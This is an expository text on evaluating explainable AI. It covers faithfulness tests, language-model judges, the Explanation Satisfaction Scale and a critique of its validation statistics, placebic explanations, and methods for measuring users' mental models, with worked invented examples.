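Researchers often split truth to the model into two criteria. Dodge and Burnett describe them as "the whole truth (completeness) and nothing but the truth (soundness)", and stress that both are matters of degree. If the AI relied on a truck and its shadow, a highlight on the truck alone is sound but incomplete. A highlight over the entire photograph is complete, but it isn't sound because it also marks fields that had no influence.

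No judge can see which pixels influenced an answer, so researchers turn to computation. One common test removes the most relevant features first, and is known as MoRF for that reason. Hu Fleischhauer, Zharova and colleagues (2026), in *XAI-Arena*, apply it to models that work on tables of data. With invented numbers, it would run as follows on a photograph:

1. Divide the photograph into 100 squares and rank them by how strongly the explanation marks them.
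2. Record the AI's score for its original answer, say 0.90 for "vehicle".
3. Blank out the top-ranked square and run the AI again. If the score falls to 0.60, the drop is 0.30.
4. Blank out the second and third squares as well, recording the total drop each time. Drops of 0.55 and 0.70 bring the average to 0.52.
5. Start again with the squares in random order. If the drops are now 0.02, 0.05 and 0.10, the average is 0.06.

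The gap between 0.52 and 0.06 suggests that the highlighted squares drove the answer. A full test continues through many more squares and reports the area under the curve of drops.

A photograph with blank squares is unlike anything the AI learned from, so the AI's score may fall simply because the picture is strange. The random order controls for this only in part. Liedeker and colleagues also cite the M4 benchmark, which showed that widely used faithfulness metrics correlate only weakly and can rank explanation methods in contradictory orders. A team should therefore choose its test in advance, or run several and report them all.

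Passing a computed test also doesn't show that people will like an explanation. Liedeker and colleagues studied *counterfactual explanations*, which show how a case would have to change for the model to give a different answer. They compared people's ratings with seven computed metrics, such as how many features the explanation changes. Across all 85 explanations, the strongest correlation was 0.31, and the other six were below 0.1 in absolute value. One metric correlated negatively with ratings for mushroom data and positively for obesity data. Each dataset had at most 30 explanations, so the study could reliably detect only large correlations within a dataset, but a metric would need a large correlation to replace human ratings.

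### How the criteria depend on the purpose

These criteria can conflict, since a complete explanation may be too long for someone in a hurry. In *Connecting Algorithmic Research and Usage Contexts*, Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2022) therefore argue that goodness depends on what the user wants the explanation for. They asked 35 XAI experts and 32 people with investment experience to rate, from 1 to 5, how important each of 12 criteria was for several purposes.

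| Criterion | Auditing a model | Supporting a decision | Assessing what an AI can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | 4.66 | 4.22 | 4.10 |
| Completeness | 4.28 | 3.34 | 3.45 |
| Comprehensibility | 3.60 | 4.07 | 4.24 |
| Communicating uncertainty | 4.06 | 4.31 | 4.24 |

Faithfulness mattered for every purpose, but participants would trade some of it for ease of understanding when getting to know a system. The experts' ratings varied with the purpose, but not detectably with the field of application, such as medicine or hiring. The experts rated personalization at 3.14 on average and the others rated it at 3.88, so expert judges may undervalue things that users want. All these ratings are opinions about imagined situations, and people may act differently with a real system.

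The photograph study is about supporting a decision, so by these ratings its judges should worry less about completeness and more about whether the highlight conveys the AI's uncertainty, which it doesn't. Participants also gave high ratings to explanations that disclose their limits. The checklist covers neither quality, and adding items on both would be easy.

### Language models as judges

A panel can rate only a limited number of explanations, so researchers have started to use language models as judges. Hu Fleischhauer and colleagues had GPT-5.4 rate explanations on eight qualities, and compared some of its ratings with those of 48 people. The rank correlation was 0.69, where 1 would mean an identical order. This figure pools four explanations and eight qualities, so it probably overstates the agreement. The model generally gave high ratings for clarity and low ones for actionability,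 and if people did the same, the two sets of ratings would correlate even if the model and the people disagreed about which explanation was clearest. Correlations on individual qualities ranged from −0.89 for actionability to 1.00 for simplicity, but each is based on only four explanations, so neither extreme means much.

*Can LLM Assist in the Evaluation of the Quality of Machine Learning Explanations?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared ratings from 38 people with ratings from 38 runs each of GPT-4o and Mistral-7.2B, both much older models, on five statements adapted from Hoffman and colleagues' work. The people and both models rated having no explanation lowest. But GPT-4o rated the two explanation methods differently on all five statements, while people did not distinguish them on any. GPT-4o's answers also varied so little between runs that even small differences were highly statistically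 significant. Running one model 38 times is not equivalent to asking 38 judges, and Wang and colleagues conclude that models can't yet replace people in rating explanations.

Newer results are still mixed. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026) compares 14 models with the human results of five explanation studies and finds that agreement depends on both the model and the task. Models may do best where people agree with each other. In *EduIllustrate* (2026), 20 experts and a model rated 30 teaching explanations. The correlation between the model's and the experts' ratings was 0.89 for logical coherence, on which the experts agreed strongly, but only about 0.40 for layout, on which they did not. In the education study with the trained panel, GPT-4o matched the experts' yes-or-no answers about 95 percent of the time. That figure is not corrected for chance, and it measures agreement with experts rather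 than users.

Model judges are least dependable on faithfulness, which the checklist also misses. GPT-5.4's faithfulness ratings had a correlation of −0.13 with the removal test results, so explanations that did better on the test got slightly lower ratings, if anything. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026), 14 models judged whether answers were correct. Adding a plausible explanation to a wrong answer made them about 13 percentage points less likely to reject it on average, although two became more likely to reject it. Hu Fleischhauer and colleagues recommend using models to screen large numbers of explanations and people to examine the cases that need attention. In the photograph study, a model could screen all 40 highlights for the two judges, while the removal test checked the highlights' faithfulness separately.

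## Asking users how satisfied they are with an explanation

The framework uses the Explanation Satisfaction Scale to ask users whether an explanation left them feeling that they understood the AI, which outside judges can't determine by assessing whether it looks clear. Hoffman and colleagues published the scale with eight statements in 2018 and cut it to seven for *Measures for explainable AI*.

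### The items and the score

Participants rate each statement from 1 ("I disagree strongly") to 5 ("I agree strongly"), with 3 as neutral. The table lists paraphrases of the 2023 statements, with the answers of one invented participant in the photograph study.

| Item | What the participant is rating | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding | the explanation lets me know how the AI works | 4 |
| Satisfaction | it is satisfying | 4 |
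| Detail | it has enough detail | 3 |
| Completeness | it seems complete | 3 |
| Use | it tells me how to use the AI | 5 |
| Goals | it is useful for what I am trying to do | 4 |
| Accuracy | it shows me how accurate the AI is | 2 |

The answers total 25 out of a possible 35, and the mean is 25 / 7 = 3.57, just over halfway between neutral and mild agreement. Hoffman and colleagues give no scoring rule, and later researchers have used both totals and means. The mean is safer because studies differ in how many items they include. A total of 25 on the eight-item form would give a mean of 3.13.

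Each item is also worth reporting separately, because the mean hides the most useful answer here, the 2 for accuracy. The 5 for use is surprising, since the outside judge said the highlight didn't help with using the AI. This participant may have treated the highlight as an instruction about where to look first.

The average may also depend on who answers. In *Explaining AI Without Code*, Abarca, Carvallo and colleagues (2026) gave the eight-item version to ten novices and ten machine-learning experts who had used a tool for building models without programming. The novices mostly agreed with the statements, while the experts were more critical of detail and completeness. With so few people, the overall difference was not quite significant (p = 0.08), but it is plausible, and a team that tests only novices may get a higher score than experts would give.

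### Groups that saw no explanation

If a control group gets no explanations to rate, the simplest solution is to leave out the satisfaction scale, but the researchers then can't compare satisfaction with and without explanations.

Another solution is to give the control group a weak explanation. In *Using Psychological Characteristics of Situations for Social Situation Comprehension in Support Agents* (2021), a software agent advised people on which meeting to attend, and the control group read nonsensical reasons, such as that it was spring. *Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI* (Newen, Bodemer and colleagues, 2025) tested pictures that show where an image classifier is uncertain. Its control group saw only the classifier's accuracy figures and rated those as the explanation. Both studies can compare the two groups' scores, but because both groups received an explanation, the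 scores don't show how having one compares with having none.

Some researchers give the control group the scale anyway. In *Features of Explainability* (2022), the control group's total averaged 25.86, compared with 27.83 for people who read counterfactual explanations and 22.79 for people who read causal ones. Neither difference from the control group was significant, and it is hard to know what people in that group thought they were rating.

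People will rate an explanation they never received, and their answers can look normal. In *The Impact of Explanations on Layperson Trust* (Woodcock, Mittelstadt and colleagues, 2021), 750 people watched a video of a symptom-checking chatbot diagnosing an illness. For 186 of them, the chatbot gave no reason for its diagnosis, but they answered the same questions as everyone else. A factor analysis of their answers still found a factor that the researchers named "depth", meaning the richness of the information, and the question about sufficient detail was strongly tied to it.

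In the photograph study, including a group with random highlights solves most of this problem, because its members can answer every item on the scale. The group with no highlights can skip the scale, and all the groups can answer a general question about how satisfied they were with the AI's help.

### Did experts agree that the items belong?

Hoffman and colleagues tested the scale in three ways and concluded that it is valid. Their figures need checking because many later studies cite the 2018 report to justify using the scale.

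The first test was of *content validity*, meaning whether the items cover the concept they are supposed to measure. At a DARPA meeting of XAI researchers, 35 people marked each of nine draft statements as essential, useful but not essential, or not necessary. The usual way to summarize such ratings is the *content validity ratio*, which C. H. Lawshe proposed in 1975. If *n* of *N* raters call an item essential,

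content validity ratio = (*n* − *N*/2) / (*N*/2).

The ratio is −1 if no rater calls the item essential, 0 if exactly half do, and +1 if all do. If 25 of 35 raters call it essential, the ratio is (25 − 17.5) / 17.5 = 0.43.

Hoffman and colleagues report average ratios of 0.43 for both raters with doctorates and those who called themselves researchers, 0.57 for others and 0.60 for computer scientists. But they counted "useful" ratings along with "essential" ones, which makes a high ratio much easier to get. If all 35 people had called an item useful and none had called it essential, it would score +1 by their count and −1 by Lawshe's. People circling answers at random would choose one of the two favorable options two-thirds of the time, for an expected ratio of 0.33, which is not far below 0.43.

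Two of the four groups also fell short of 0.50, the report's own minimum for an average. The report accepts the lower figures because its sample was relatively large. That argument would be fair under Lawshe's count, where 23 "essential" ratings out of 35 (a ratio of 0.31) would be unlikely to arise by chance, but it doesn't work when "useful" ratings count as well. The groups are also not separate samples, since the occupations listed in the report add up to 53 people.

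The exercise improved the scale. The statement that the explanation "contains irrelevant details", the only one for which agreement was a bad sign, confused many raters, so the team dropped it, leaving eight. XAI researchers found most of the items at least useful, but we can't tell from their ratings whether the items cover what matters to users, because the raters were mostly computer scientists, engineers and research managers.

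### Checking the alpha

The second test was of reliability, using Cronbach's alpha. Suppose the 60 people in the photograph study's explanation group complete the seven-item scale. Each item has a variance of 1, so the item variances add up to 7, and the variance of the total scores is 24.5. Then

alpha = (7 / 6) × (1 − 7 / 24.5) = 0.83.

If the items all vary by about the same amount, alpha depends on only two things, the number of items *k* and the average correlation between pairs of items, *r*:

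alpha = *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*).

Hoffman and colleagues report an alpha of 0.86 and an average correlation between items of 0.71, but these can't both be right for eight items. An average correlation of 0.71 would give an alpha of 0.95, while an alpha of 0.86 implies an average correlation of about 0.43.

The report also gives each item's correlation with the total score, which ranges from 0.41 to 0.76. That range fits the lower figure, because eight items that correlate with each other at 0.43 would each correlate with the total at about 0.71. The report therefore probably gives the average item-total correlation under the wrong name. The alpha of 0.86 is unaffected, and it is good for a short questionnaire.

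The report doesn't say whose answers were used to calculate the alpha, and the only ratings it has mentioned by that point are the 35 experts' opinions on whether each item was necessary. If the alpha comes from those, it shows that experts who rated one item as necessary tended to rate the others the same way, but not that users answer consistently about an explanation.

Later studies with real participants have found lower values. Abarca and colleagues report an alpha of 0.74, though with 20 people the true value could be from about 0.5 to 0.9. Newen and colleagues report 0.746 for a German translation tested with 196 people. Both values meet the usual rule-of-thumb minimum of 0.7. Alpha can differ between groups, so researchers should calculate it for each study.

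### Good and bad explanations

The third test checked whether the scale could distinguish good explanations from bad ones. The explanations covered how cruise control works, how computers predict hurricanes, and how phones find directions. Experts wrote the good explanations and the researchers wrote the bad ones. Eight volunteers, all students or junior researchers at the researchers' own institute, rated them. The good explanations averaged 42.75 (standard deviation 3.40) and the bad ones 30.00 (standard deviation 11.46).

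Eight items scored up to 5 can total at most 40, so the reported mean of 42.75 is impossible. The volunteers probably completed the nine-item draft, which has a maximum of 45 and includes the item the team says it had dropped. If so, the means per item were 4.75 for the good explanations and 3.33 for the bad ones. Even explanations written to be bad would then have scored slightly above neutral, so a mean of 3.5 in another study may not show that users were satisfied.

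The statistical test also has an error. The report gives F(1,6) = .455 with p < .08, but an F of 0.455 with those degrees of freedom would give a p-value of about 0.53. If four people rated the good explanations and four rated the bad ones, the means and standard deviations give an F of 4.55 and a p-value of 0.077. That matches the reported p-value, so the decimal point in F was most likely misplaced.

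With this correction, the good explanations scored 12.75 points higher, about 1.5 standard deviations, with a 95 percent confidence interval from roughly −2 to 27. The difference is in the hoped-for direction, but its size is almost unknown. The test was also easy, because the bad explanations were sparse and partly false. The volunteers read short texts and did not use an AI system, although the scale is meant for users who have received explanations while working with one.

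The 2018 evidence therefore supports using the scale as a reasonable set of questions with decent internal consistency. It doesn't establish that the scale can detect the differences most studies look for, such as between two styles of highlight. *Measures for explainable AI* presents the seven-item version without any of these figures.

### Explanations with no content

A harder test is whether users can tell a useful explanation from one that only sounds like an explanation. Researchers call the second kind *placebic*, after *placebo*. The idea goes back to a 1978 study in which Ellen Langer and colleagues found that people accepted an uninformative excuse when the inconvenience was small.

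Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Beyond Satisfaction*, tested this with decisions about US Social Security, the public pension, where a person who files later receives larger monthly payments for fewer years. They recruited 189 people online and randomly assigned them to three groups of 63. Everyone practiced on ten cases, choosing a filing age for a single person or a couple and then seeing the best answer. One group saw nothing more. The second also read a placebic explanation, for example that filing at 70 brings this person the most benefits in the long run. The third read an actionable one, for example that this person will live a long time and so should file later to get larger payments. All three groups then took a test of ten new cases without help.

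| Average error, in years | No explanation | Placebic | Actionable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice | 3.23 | 3.36 | 2.95 |
| Test | 2.87 | 3.05 | 2.52 |

On the test, people who had read actionable explanations made significantly smaller errors than people who had read placebic ones (p = 0.0025). They also did better than people who had no explanations, though the difference was not quite significant for errors (p = 0.07) and was significant for accuracy bonuses (p = 0.04). People who had read placebic explanations did about as well as people who had none, within the half-year margin that the researchers had set for counting two groups as equivalent.

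Afterwards, participants rated statements on a scale from 1 to 7. Satisfaction with the AI agent was practically the same for placebic and actionable explanations. Because failing to find a difference doesn't show that two groups are alike, Shymanski and colleagues also tested for equivalence, and found that the two groups' ratings were equivalent to within half a point (p = 0.048).

This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to use satisfaction as a substitute for understanding, but it is less of a problem for the Explanation Satisfaction Scale, because the researchers wrote their own statements instead of using the scale's. Only one of their three statements about the agent mentioned explanations. The other two asked whether participants enjoyed the agent and enjoyed collaborating with it. Three further statements asked whether the explanations had helped, which is closer to what the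 scale asks. The actionable explanations scored about 0.3 standard deviations higher on these, but the study could not establish either a difference (p = 0.09) or equivalence (p = 0.42). A study with groups of 63 would usually miss a difference that small, so users may have noticed some of the missing content.

Participants who made smaller errors on the test also rated the explanations as more helpful (a correlation of −0.32 between error and rating). They gave these ratings after the test, having seen how they did on each case, so doing well may have made the explanations seem better. This is less of a risk in the photograph study, because participants never learn the right answers.

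The experiment also casts some doubt on the claim that almost any explanation raises satisfaction. All three groups rated the practice section, and the placebic group was not significantly more satisfied with it than the group with no explanations (p = 0.61), although the researchers had expected it to be. Shymanski and colleagues had also found no significant differences in satisfaction in their earlier chess study of 96 people. People in that study who received no explanations also answered the questions about the agent, and their ratings were if anything slightly higher. So merely giving an explanation may raise satisfaction less than people expect, at least when users can already see from the task whether they were right.

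Each participant in these studies saw only one kind of explanation. People might find a placebic explanation disappointing if they had just read a real one. At the end of the photograph study, when it could no longer affect the main results, researchers could test this by showing some participants both real and random highlights and asking which they preferred. People may recognize random highlights as meaningless more easily than empty sentences, because a patch over an empty field is visibly wrong. Shymanski and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Nourani and colleagues in which meaningful and meaningless heatmaps led to different levels of confidence among users.

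### Other questionnaires

The best-known alternative is the System Causability Scale. In *Measuring the Quality of Explanations*, Holzinger, Carrington and Müller (2019) modeled it on a popular ten-item usability questionnaire. It also has ten items, answered from 1 to 5, and is aimed mainly at medicine. Respondents rate whether the data included all the relevant causal factors, whether they could change the level of detail, whether they understood the explanations without help, and whether the explanations arrived promptly. The score is the total divided by 50.

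In the published example, a doctor rated a tool that estimates the risk of heart disease. The answers were 3, 5, 5, 5, 5, 3, 5, 3, 4 and 5, which add up to 43 out of 50 and give a score of 0.86. The lowest possible score is 0.20, not 0, so the doctor's score is about 83 percent of the way up the scale, not 86 percent. Someone who answered "neutral" to everything would score 0.60.

This doctor was the paper's only respondent, and Holzinger and colleagues describe a proper evaluation as still in progress. They also warn that the answers are ranks, so the step from 1 to 2 may not equal the step from 4 to 5. The same is true of the Explanation Satisfaction Scale, which is a reason to report how many people chose each answer as well as the mean.

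The translators of an Italian version asked a panel of experts to assess the items. *Quality of explanation of xAI from the prespective of Italian end-users* (2025) reports that one item, on whether most people would learn to understand the explanations quickly, fell below the required content validity ratio of 0.49. The translators removed it and reworded three others that scored slightly too low. *Measures for explainable AI* notes that the original scale mixes the quality of the explanation with the user's satisfaction, two things the framework treats separately.

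Another option is the XAI Experience Quality scale. Wijekoon, Wiratunga and colleagues (2024), in *XEQ Scale for Evaluating XAI Experience Quality*, argue that the older scales suit a single explanation, but users increasingly get several, for instance by asking a chatbot follow-up questions. They gathered 33 items from the framework's goodness, satisfaction and trust instruments and the System Causability Scale, and added seven on interaction. They then merged overlapping items, had 13 XAI experts rate the remaining 32, and kept 18. The final items cover learning, usefulness for the task, fulfilment of the user's needs, and engagement.

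The researchers tested this scale much more thoroughly than the other two. They designed good and bad versions of two systems, one recommending courses to students and one dealing with welfare applications, and 238 people each rated one version. The good versions averaged 70.96 out of 90 (3.94 per item) and the bad ones 57.97 (3.22 per item). The paper reports a difference of 1.76 standard deviations, but this looks too high. The p-value of its t-test implies about 0.8, which fits better with the finding that a classifier trained on the answers could tell which version a person had seen only 63 percent of the time. Still, 0.8 is a large difference, and it comes from 238 people instead of eight.

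Thirty-five participants answered the new scale again after four weeks, and their two scores had a correlation of 0.76. Neither version of the framework reports a test-retest correlation for the Explanation Satisfaction Scale. The new scale's alpha is 0.96, partly because it is long. Lengthening the 2018 scale from eight items to 18, with the same average correlation between items, would raise its alpha from 0.86 to 0.93 even if the questions were no better.

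The content ratings were weaker. The experts unanimously found only 22 percent of the items relevant, against a target of 80 percent, and the average item also scored slightly below its target. One factor dominated the answers, so the four subscores are probably not very distinct. Some items cover trust and confidence in the AI, so the scale reintroduces the overlap that the IHMC team removed in 2023.

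In *Development of a Human-Centred Psychometric Test* (2023), Vilone and Longo present another questionnaire for rating explanation methods. After a pilot study, they revised it and checked it with factor analysis, Cronbach's alpha and a comparison with computed metrics.

The Explanation Satisfaction Scale remains the sensible choice for the photograph study, because each highlight is a single explanation that participants can't ask questions about. The XAI Experience Quality scale would be better for testing a chatbot that answers follow-up questions. The System Causability Scale suits clinicians who know which causal factors should be in the data, but crowd workers would have to guess those factors.

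### Changing the wording

Every study has to put its own system's name into the scale's statements, and many make other changes. *Relevant Irrelevance* (2024) asks how the AI makes its decision instead of how it works, leaves out an item that didn't apply, and asks whether the explanations were useful for predicting the AI's decisions. *Tell me more* (2024) uses six of the items to compare two versions of a banking chatbot, but notes that the scale was not designed for whole conversations. Woodcock and colleagues changed the scale the most, turning it into a 12-question measure of trust for laypeople, with three questions each on faith, reliance, satisfaction and comprehension.

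In their results, answers to the rebuilt scale did not fall into the four intended groups. They formed three factors for migraine, which most people know, and two for temporal arteritis, a rare inflammation of the arteries. People apparently judged different qualities depending on how much they already knew, so an average score for one illness didn't mean quite the same as an average score for the other.

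Smaller changes to the scale also cause trouble. *Preliminary Quantitative Study on Explainability and Trust in AI Systems* (2025) uses the seven statements of the 2023 version but asks for answers from 1 to 7 instead of 1 to 5, and credits the scale to a different framework. A mean of 5 is then two-thirds of the way up the scale, equivalent to 3.67 on the original, but a reader who didn't notice the change might take it for a perfect score.

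In the photograph study, the statements should say "how the AI reached its answers" instead of "how the AI works", as in the judges' checklist, because that wording fits a highlight better. The researchers should first ask a few people to say in their own words what each statement means. They should then publish the exact statements with the results, so that readers don't compare the scores with those from a study that used different statements.

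## Finding out what users understand about the system

Because users can be satisfied with an explanation and still misunderstand the AI, researchers need to test mental models separately. They can't observe a mental model directly, so they ask people to say, draw or predict something and infer the model from their responses.

Suppose the developers in the photograph study know that their AI relies heavily on the shadow beside a vehicle. It therefore misses trucks parked under trees and sometimes mistakes a shed with a similar shadow for a vehicle. The researchers want to know how much of this the participants have worked out.

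### Eleven ways to draw out a mental model

Hoffman and colleagues list eleven methods, most of them from cognitive psychology, education and work on early expert systems. The table lists them roughly in order of the effort they require from researchers and gives a version of each for the photograph study.

| Method | What a participant would do | What researchers learn | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
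| Nearest neighbor | pick the written account of the AI closest to their own belief | which ready-made account they lean toward | people may recognize an account they couldn't have produced |
| Prediction | say what the AI will answer on new photographs | whether their beliefs lead to correct expectations | the choice of photographs needs a clear rationale |
| Card sorting | group cards marked "shadow", "truck" and "road" by similarity | which ideas they connect | nothing about how or why the ideas connect |
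| Glitch detection | find errors planted in an account of the AI | which false claims they accept | somebody has to invent plausible errors |
| ShadowBox | criticize an account, then compare their criticisms with an expert's | what they accept and reject | a partial picture |
| Self-explanation | write down how the AI decides | their account in their own words | writing it can change what they think |
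| Diagramming | draw ideas and label the links between them | how the ideas fit together, including causes | slow to draw and score |
| Retrospection | describe their reasoning afterwards, perhaps over a replay | how they remember reaching their answers | people overestimate what they understand |
| Structured interview | answer prepared questions | selected points in depth | depends on the interviewer's skill |
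| Think-aloud | talk while judging photographs | reasoning as it happens | long transcripts to analyze |
| Think-aloud with questions | answer questions while judging | reasoning at chosen moments | both the transcripts and the need for skill |

The order is only approximate, because retrospection takes little effort as a questionnaire but a lot as a recorded conversation. The methods that take less effort mostly give people something to react to. This makes the answers easy to score, but it also gives participants information they may not have had. For example, someone who has never thought about shadows will start thinking about them when they find a card marked "shadow".

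The list leaves out two useful options that Mueller and colleagues mention, direct knowledge tests and a task in which participants list reasons why an AI system might fail. The failure-listing task suits the photograph study because knowing when to overrule the AI depends on knowing where it fails.

The framework calls for more than one method, so all 120 participants in the photograph study could do a prediction task after the last questionnaires. The 12 chosen for closer study would then draw a diagram, do the interview, and finish with ShadowBox Lite, a short version of ShadowBox. ShadowBox Lite has to come last because it begins by showing participants an account of the AI, which they could otherwise copy into their diagrams.

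### A prediction task, step by step

Hoffman and colleagues want each prediction to come with a confidence rating and a reason in the participant's own words. The task could run like this:

1. Show 20 new photographs, one at a time, without the AI's answer or a highlight. A highlight around a truck would give the answer away.
2. Ask whether the AI will mark the photograph as containing a vehicle.
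3. Ask how confident the participant is, from 50 percent (a pure guess) to 100 percent.
4. On five of the photographs, ask for the reason. Asking every time would leave the researchers with 2,400 reasons to read instead of 600.

Suppose the group without explanations predicts 12.4 of the 20 answers correctly on average, and the group with explanations 12.6. With 60 people in each group, both averages are clearly above the 10 expected from tossing a coin. But the difference between the groups is 0.2, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about −0.6 to 1.0. The highlights probably helped people predict at most one more photograph in 20, and may not have helped at all.

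Coin-tossing is also too low a baseline. Participants judge 70 percent of photographs correctly on their own, and the AI judges 80 percent correctly. A participant who knows nothing about the AI and always predicts that it will agree with them will be right when both are correct (0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56) or both are mistaken (0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06). That is 62 percent of the time, or 12.4 photographs out of 20. The group without explanations may therefore have learned nothing about the AI. This calculation assumes that people and the AI make mistakes independently. If they tend to make mistakes on the same photographs, the figure is higher.

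The remedy is to choose 20 photographs, half of which the AI gets wrong. Participants who predict that the AI will give their own answer are then right only 50 percent of the time, so a group can score above 10 only if its members know something about the AI. Half of the AI's answers should also be "vehicle", so that people can't score well by making the same prediction every time. The extra errors can't distort the trust scores, because participants have already completed the trust questionnaires.

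Confidence ratings can reveal harm that accuracy alone would miss. Suppose users without explanations predict the AI's behavior with 62 percent accuracy and 70 percent average confidence, while users with explanations have 63 percent accuracy and 81 percent average confidence. The first group is overconfident by 8 points and the second by 18. The explanations would then have made users more confident in their understanding of the AI without improving it.

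The prediction task needs some changes when the system is a language model. The model's answers are open-ended, so researchers would have to restrict them to a fixed set, such as yes or no, before they could score users' predictions. The model may also answer the same question differently on different occasions. If it gives its usual answer only 90 percent of the time, even a user who understood it perfectly would predict about 90 percent of its answers correctly, so researchers should compare users' scores with 90 percent rather than 100 percent.

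Researchers also need to distinguish users' understanding of the AI from their understanding of the task. Shymanski and colleagues describe the test in their Social Security experiment as an objective measure of participants' mental models. The correct filing ages came from an online calculator, so choosing the best age meant predicting the calculator's answer. That works when the system is right by definition, but the test couldn't show whether participants would have noticed a mistake by the calculator, and noticing mistakes is what users of a fallible AI most need to do.

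### Scoring what people write and draw

Researchers need a way to score written accounts, interviews and diagrams. Hoffman and colleagues break each account into *propositions*, simple statements that link two ideas, and compare them with an expert's. In their example, an expert explains that a cruise control unit detects the drive shaft's rotation from a magnet mounted on the shaft and calculates the car's speed. The unit controls an electric motor connected to the accelerator linkage, and the cruise control adjusts the engine speed until the driver disengages it.

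By their count, this contains 10 concepts (such as car speed), 7 relations (such as "mounted on") and 6 propositions (such as "control unit calculates car speed"). Now take an invented user who writes:

*The control unit calculates the car's speed. It controls an electric motor somewhere near the accelerator linkage. The cruise control adjusts the gears to keep the engine speed constant.*

| | In the expert's account | Also in the user's | Score |
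|---|---|---|---|
| Concepts | 10 | 6: control unit, car speed, electric motor, accelerator linkage, cruise control, engine speed | 60% |
| Relations | 7 | 3: calculates, controls, adjusts | 43% |
| Propositions | 6 | 2: the unit calculates the speed, the unit controls the motor | 33% |

The user's last sentence repeats the false claim about gears from the framework's deliberately bad explanation, but it still earned credit for two concepts and a relation. Without it, the user would have scored 40 percent for concepts and 29 percent for relations. The false belief raised both of those scores but not the score for propositions, so researchers should treat the proposition score as the main one and count wrong statements separately. The user made one wrong statement, two right ones, and one too vague to judge.

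The percentages measure completeness relative to one expert's account, so a user who knows that touching the brake switches cruise control off gets no credit for it, because the expert left it out. Different coders may also count concepts differently. Hoffman and colleagues give the totals but name only a few of the concepts, and a reader can easily find nine in the expert's account and be unsure of the tenth. At least two people should independently code a sample of the accounts and report their agreement, as judges of explanation goodness should.

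Diagrams are scored the same way. A participant in the photograph study might write "AI", "shadow", "vehicle" and "trees", then draw an arrow from "AI" to "shadow" labeled "looks for" and another from "trees" to "shadow" labeled "hide". Each labeled arrow is one proposition, so the researchers can compare it with a diagram drawn by the developers. Card sorting would have shown that the participant connects trees with shadows, but not that they think trees cause the AI to miss things. With six diagrams from each group, comparing average scores would mean very little. The diagrams are more useful for listing misconceptions, which the researchers can look for in the 600 written reasons.

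ShadowBox Lite is quicker. The researchers ask a question, such as how cruise control works, and offer an explanation. The participant lists what is right and helpful about it and what is wrong or problematic, then compares the list with an expert's. In the framework's example, the participant reads the cruise control account above and objects that cruise control doesn't detect the engine speed. But in that account, the unit detects the rotation of the drive shaft, not the engine speed, which it adjusts. The objection shows that the participant confused drive shaft rotation with engine speed, which asking "do you understand?" would not have revealed.

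Researchers should score only what participants write before seeing the expert's list. Comparing their answers with the list is meant to help them learn, so anything they write afterwards partly reflects what they learned from it.

### The Oregon State studies

A DARPA-funded group at Oregon State University ran a series of studies in which people watched an AI play a strategy game. In *Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning*, Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2020) asked participants both to predict the AI's actions and to describe in writing how it worked, so their results show whether the two measures agree.

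One study used an AI that had learned by trial and error to move a tank and choose which of the objects around it to attack. The 124 participants were mostly students, and none were computer science majors or had taken an AI course. After a tutorial, each participant watched the AI make 14 decisions. Before each decision, they clicked on the object they expected the AI to attack and wrote down why. Then they saw what it did.

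One group got no explanations. A second saw heat maps of what had most affected the AI's calculations, a third saw bars showing how many points the AI expected to gain or lose from each possible attack, and a fourth saw both the heat maps and the bars. At the end, all the participants described in writing how the AI made decisions.

The researchers scored the descriptions out of 100. Participants earned 25 points for each of four main ideas, such as that the AI tries to maximize its score. They also received small bonuses for subtler observations and small deductions for misconceptions. Two researchers independently coded a fifth of the descriptions and agreed on 90 percent. Changing the size of the bonuses and deductions made little difference to how the groups compared.

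Participants who saw both kinds of explanation wrote better descriptions than those who saw none (p = 0.005). The gap was large, at about 23 points as estimated from the published analysis of variance. However, at three of the 14 decisions, the group with both explanations made the least accurate predictions of the four groups and the group with none made the most accurate. If explanations made no difference, this pattern would occur at about one decision in 12, so three in 14 is suggestive but could be chance.

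Too much information is a plausible cause. The group with both explanations had to read up to four rows of heat maps as well as the bars, and had only eight minutes for most decisions. People who had seen the bars also often tried to predict what the next set of bars would look like. Those who had seen only the bars cited the state of the game less than any other group.

The average accuracy would have hidden most of these differences between decisions. At four decisions, at least 75 percent of the people without explanations predicted correctly, so explanations could not help much. At others, every group did worse than random guessing among the map's four quadrants. The bars seemed to help at the three decisions involving enemy tanks, which the AI ignored unless there was no other enemy. Anderson and colleagues left out confidence ratings for lack of time, so we can't tell whether people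 knew which predictions they had gotten wrong.

The AI had also sometimes attacked its own side at random during training, and it continued to predict penalties for this even when attacking enemies. Developers would want users to spot this kind of flaw, but only eight participants did. All eight had seen the bars, the most relevant explanation, but very few of the participants who saw the bars noticed the flaw.

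### Giving people a process

Dodge, Anderson and colleagues (2021) review the series in *From “no clear winner” to an effective Explainable Artificial Intelligence process* and speculate that people may struggle to form a coherent model of an AI that has no coherent model itself. They therefore built a second AI for a game based on StarCraft 2. It predicted the consequences of its moves several steps ahead, and users could inspect those predictions.

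Eleven people saw these explanations, and another 11 saw explanations of an AI without a model of the future. The first group made 48 statements about the AI's reasoning that drew on the explanations, and the second made 20. Ten people in the first group made at least one such statement, compared with five in the second. People therefore used the richer explanations more, though those explanations also gave them more to talk about. The counts don't show that people understood the AI better, because a wrong inference counted as much as a right one.

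The researchers concluded that participants were spending much of their effort working out how to assess the AI. Mai, Khanna and Dodge point out that without a set process, two people may reach different verdicts on the same AI only because they assessed it differently. The researchers adapted the after-action review, which the US Army developed in the 1970s for discussing training exercises. A facilitator first explains the domain and the AI's objective. Then, for each decision, the facilitator reviews what was supposed to happen, and the assessor states what did happen, why, and what they learned. At the end, the assessor draws general lessons.

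In the earliest study, 11 people took part one at a time and answered these questions on index cards after every third decision. In two such studies, Dodge, Khanna and colleagues found that participants felt the process helped them organize their thoughts and that they considered the AI from a wide range of perspectives.

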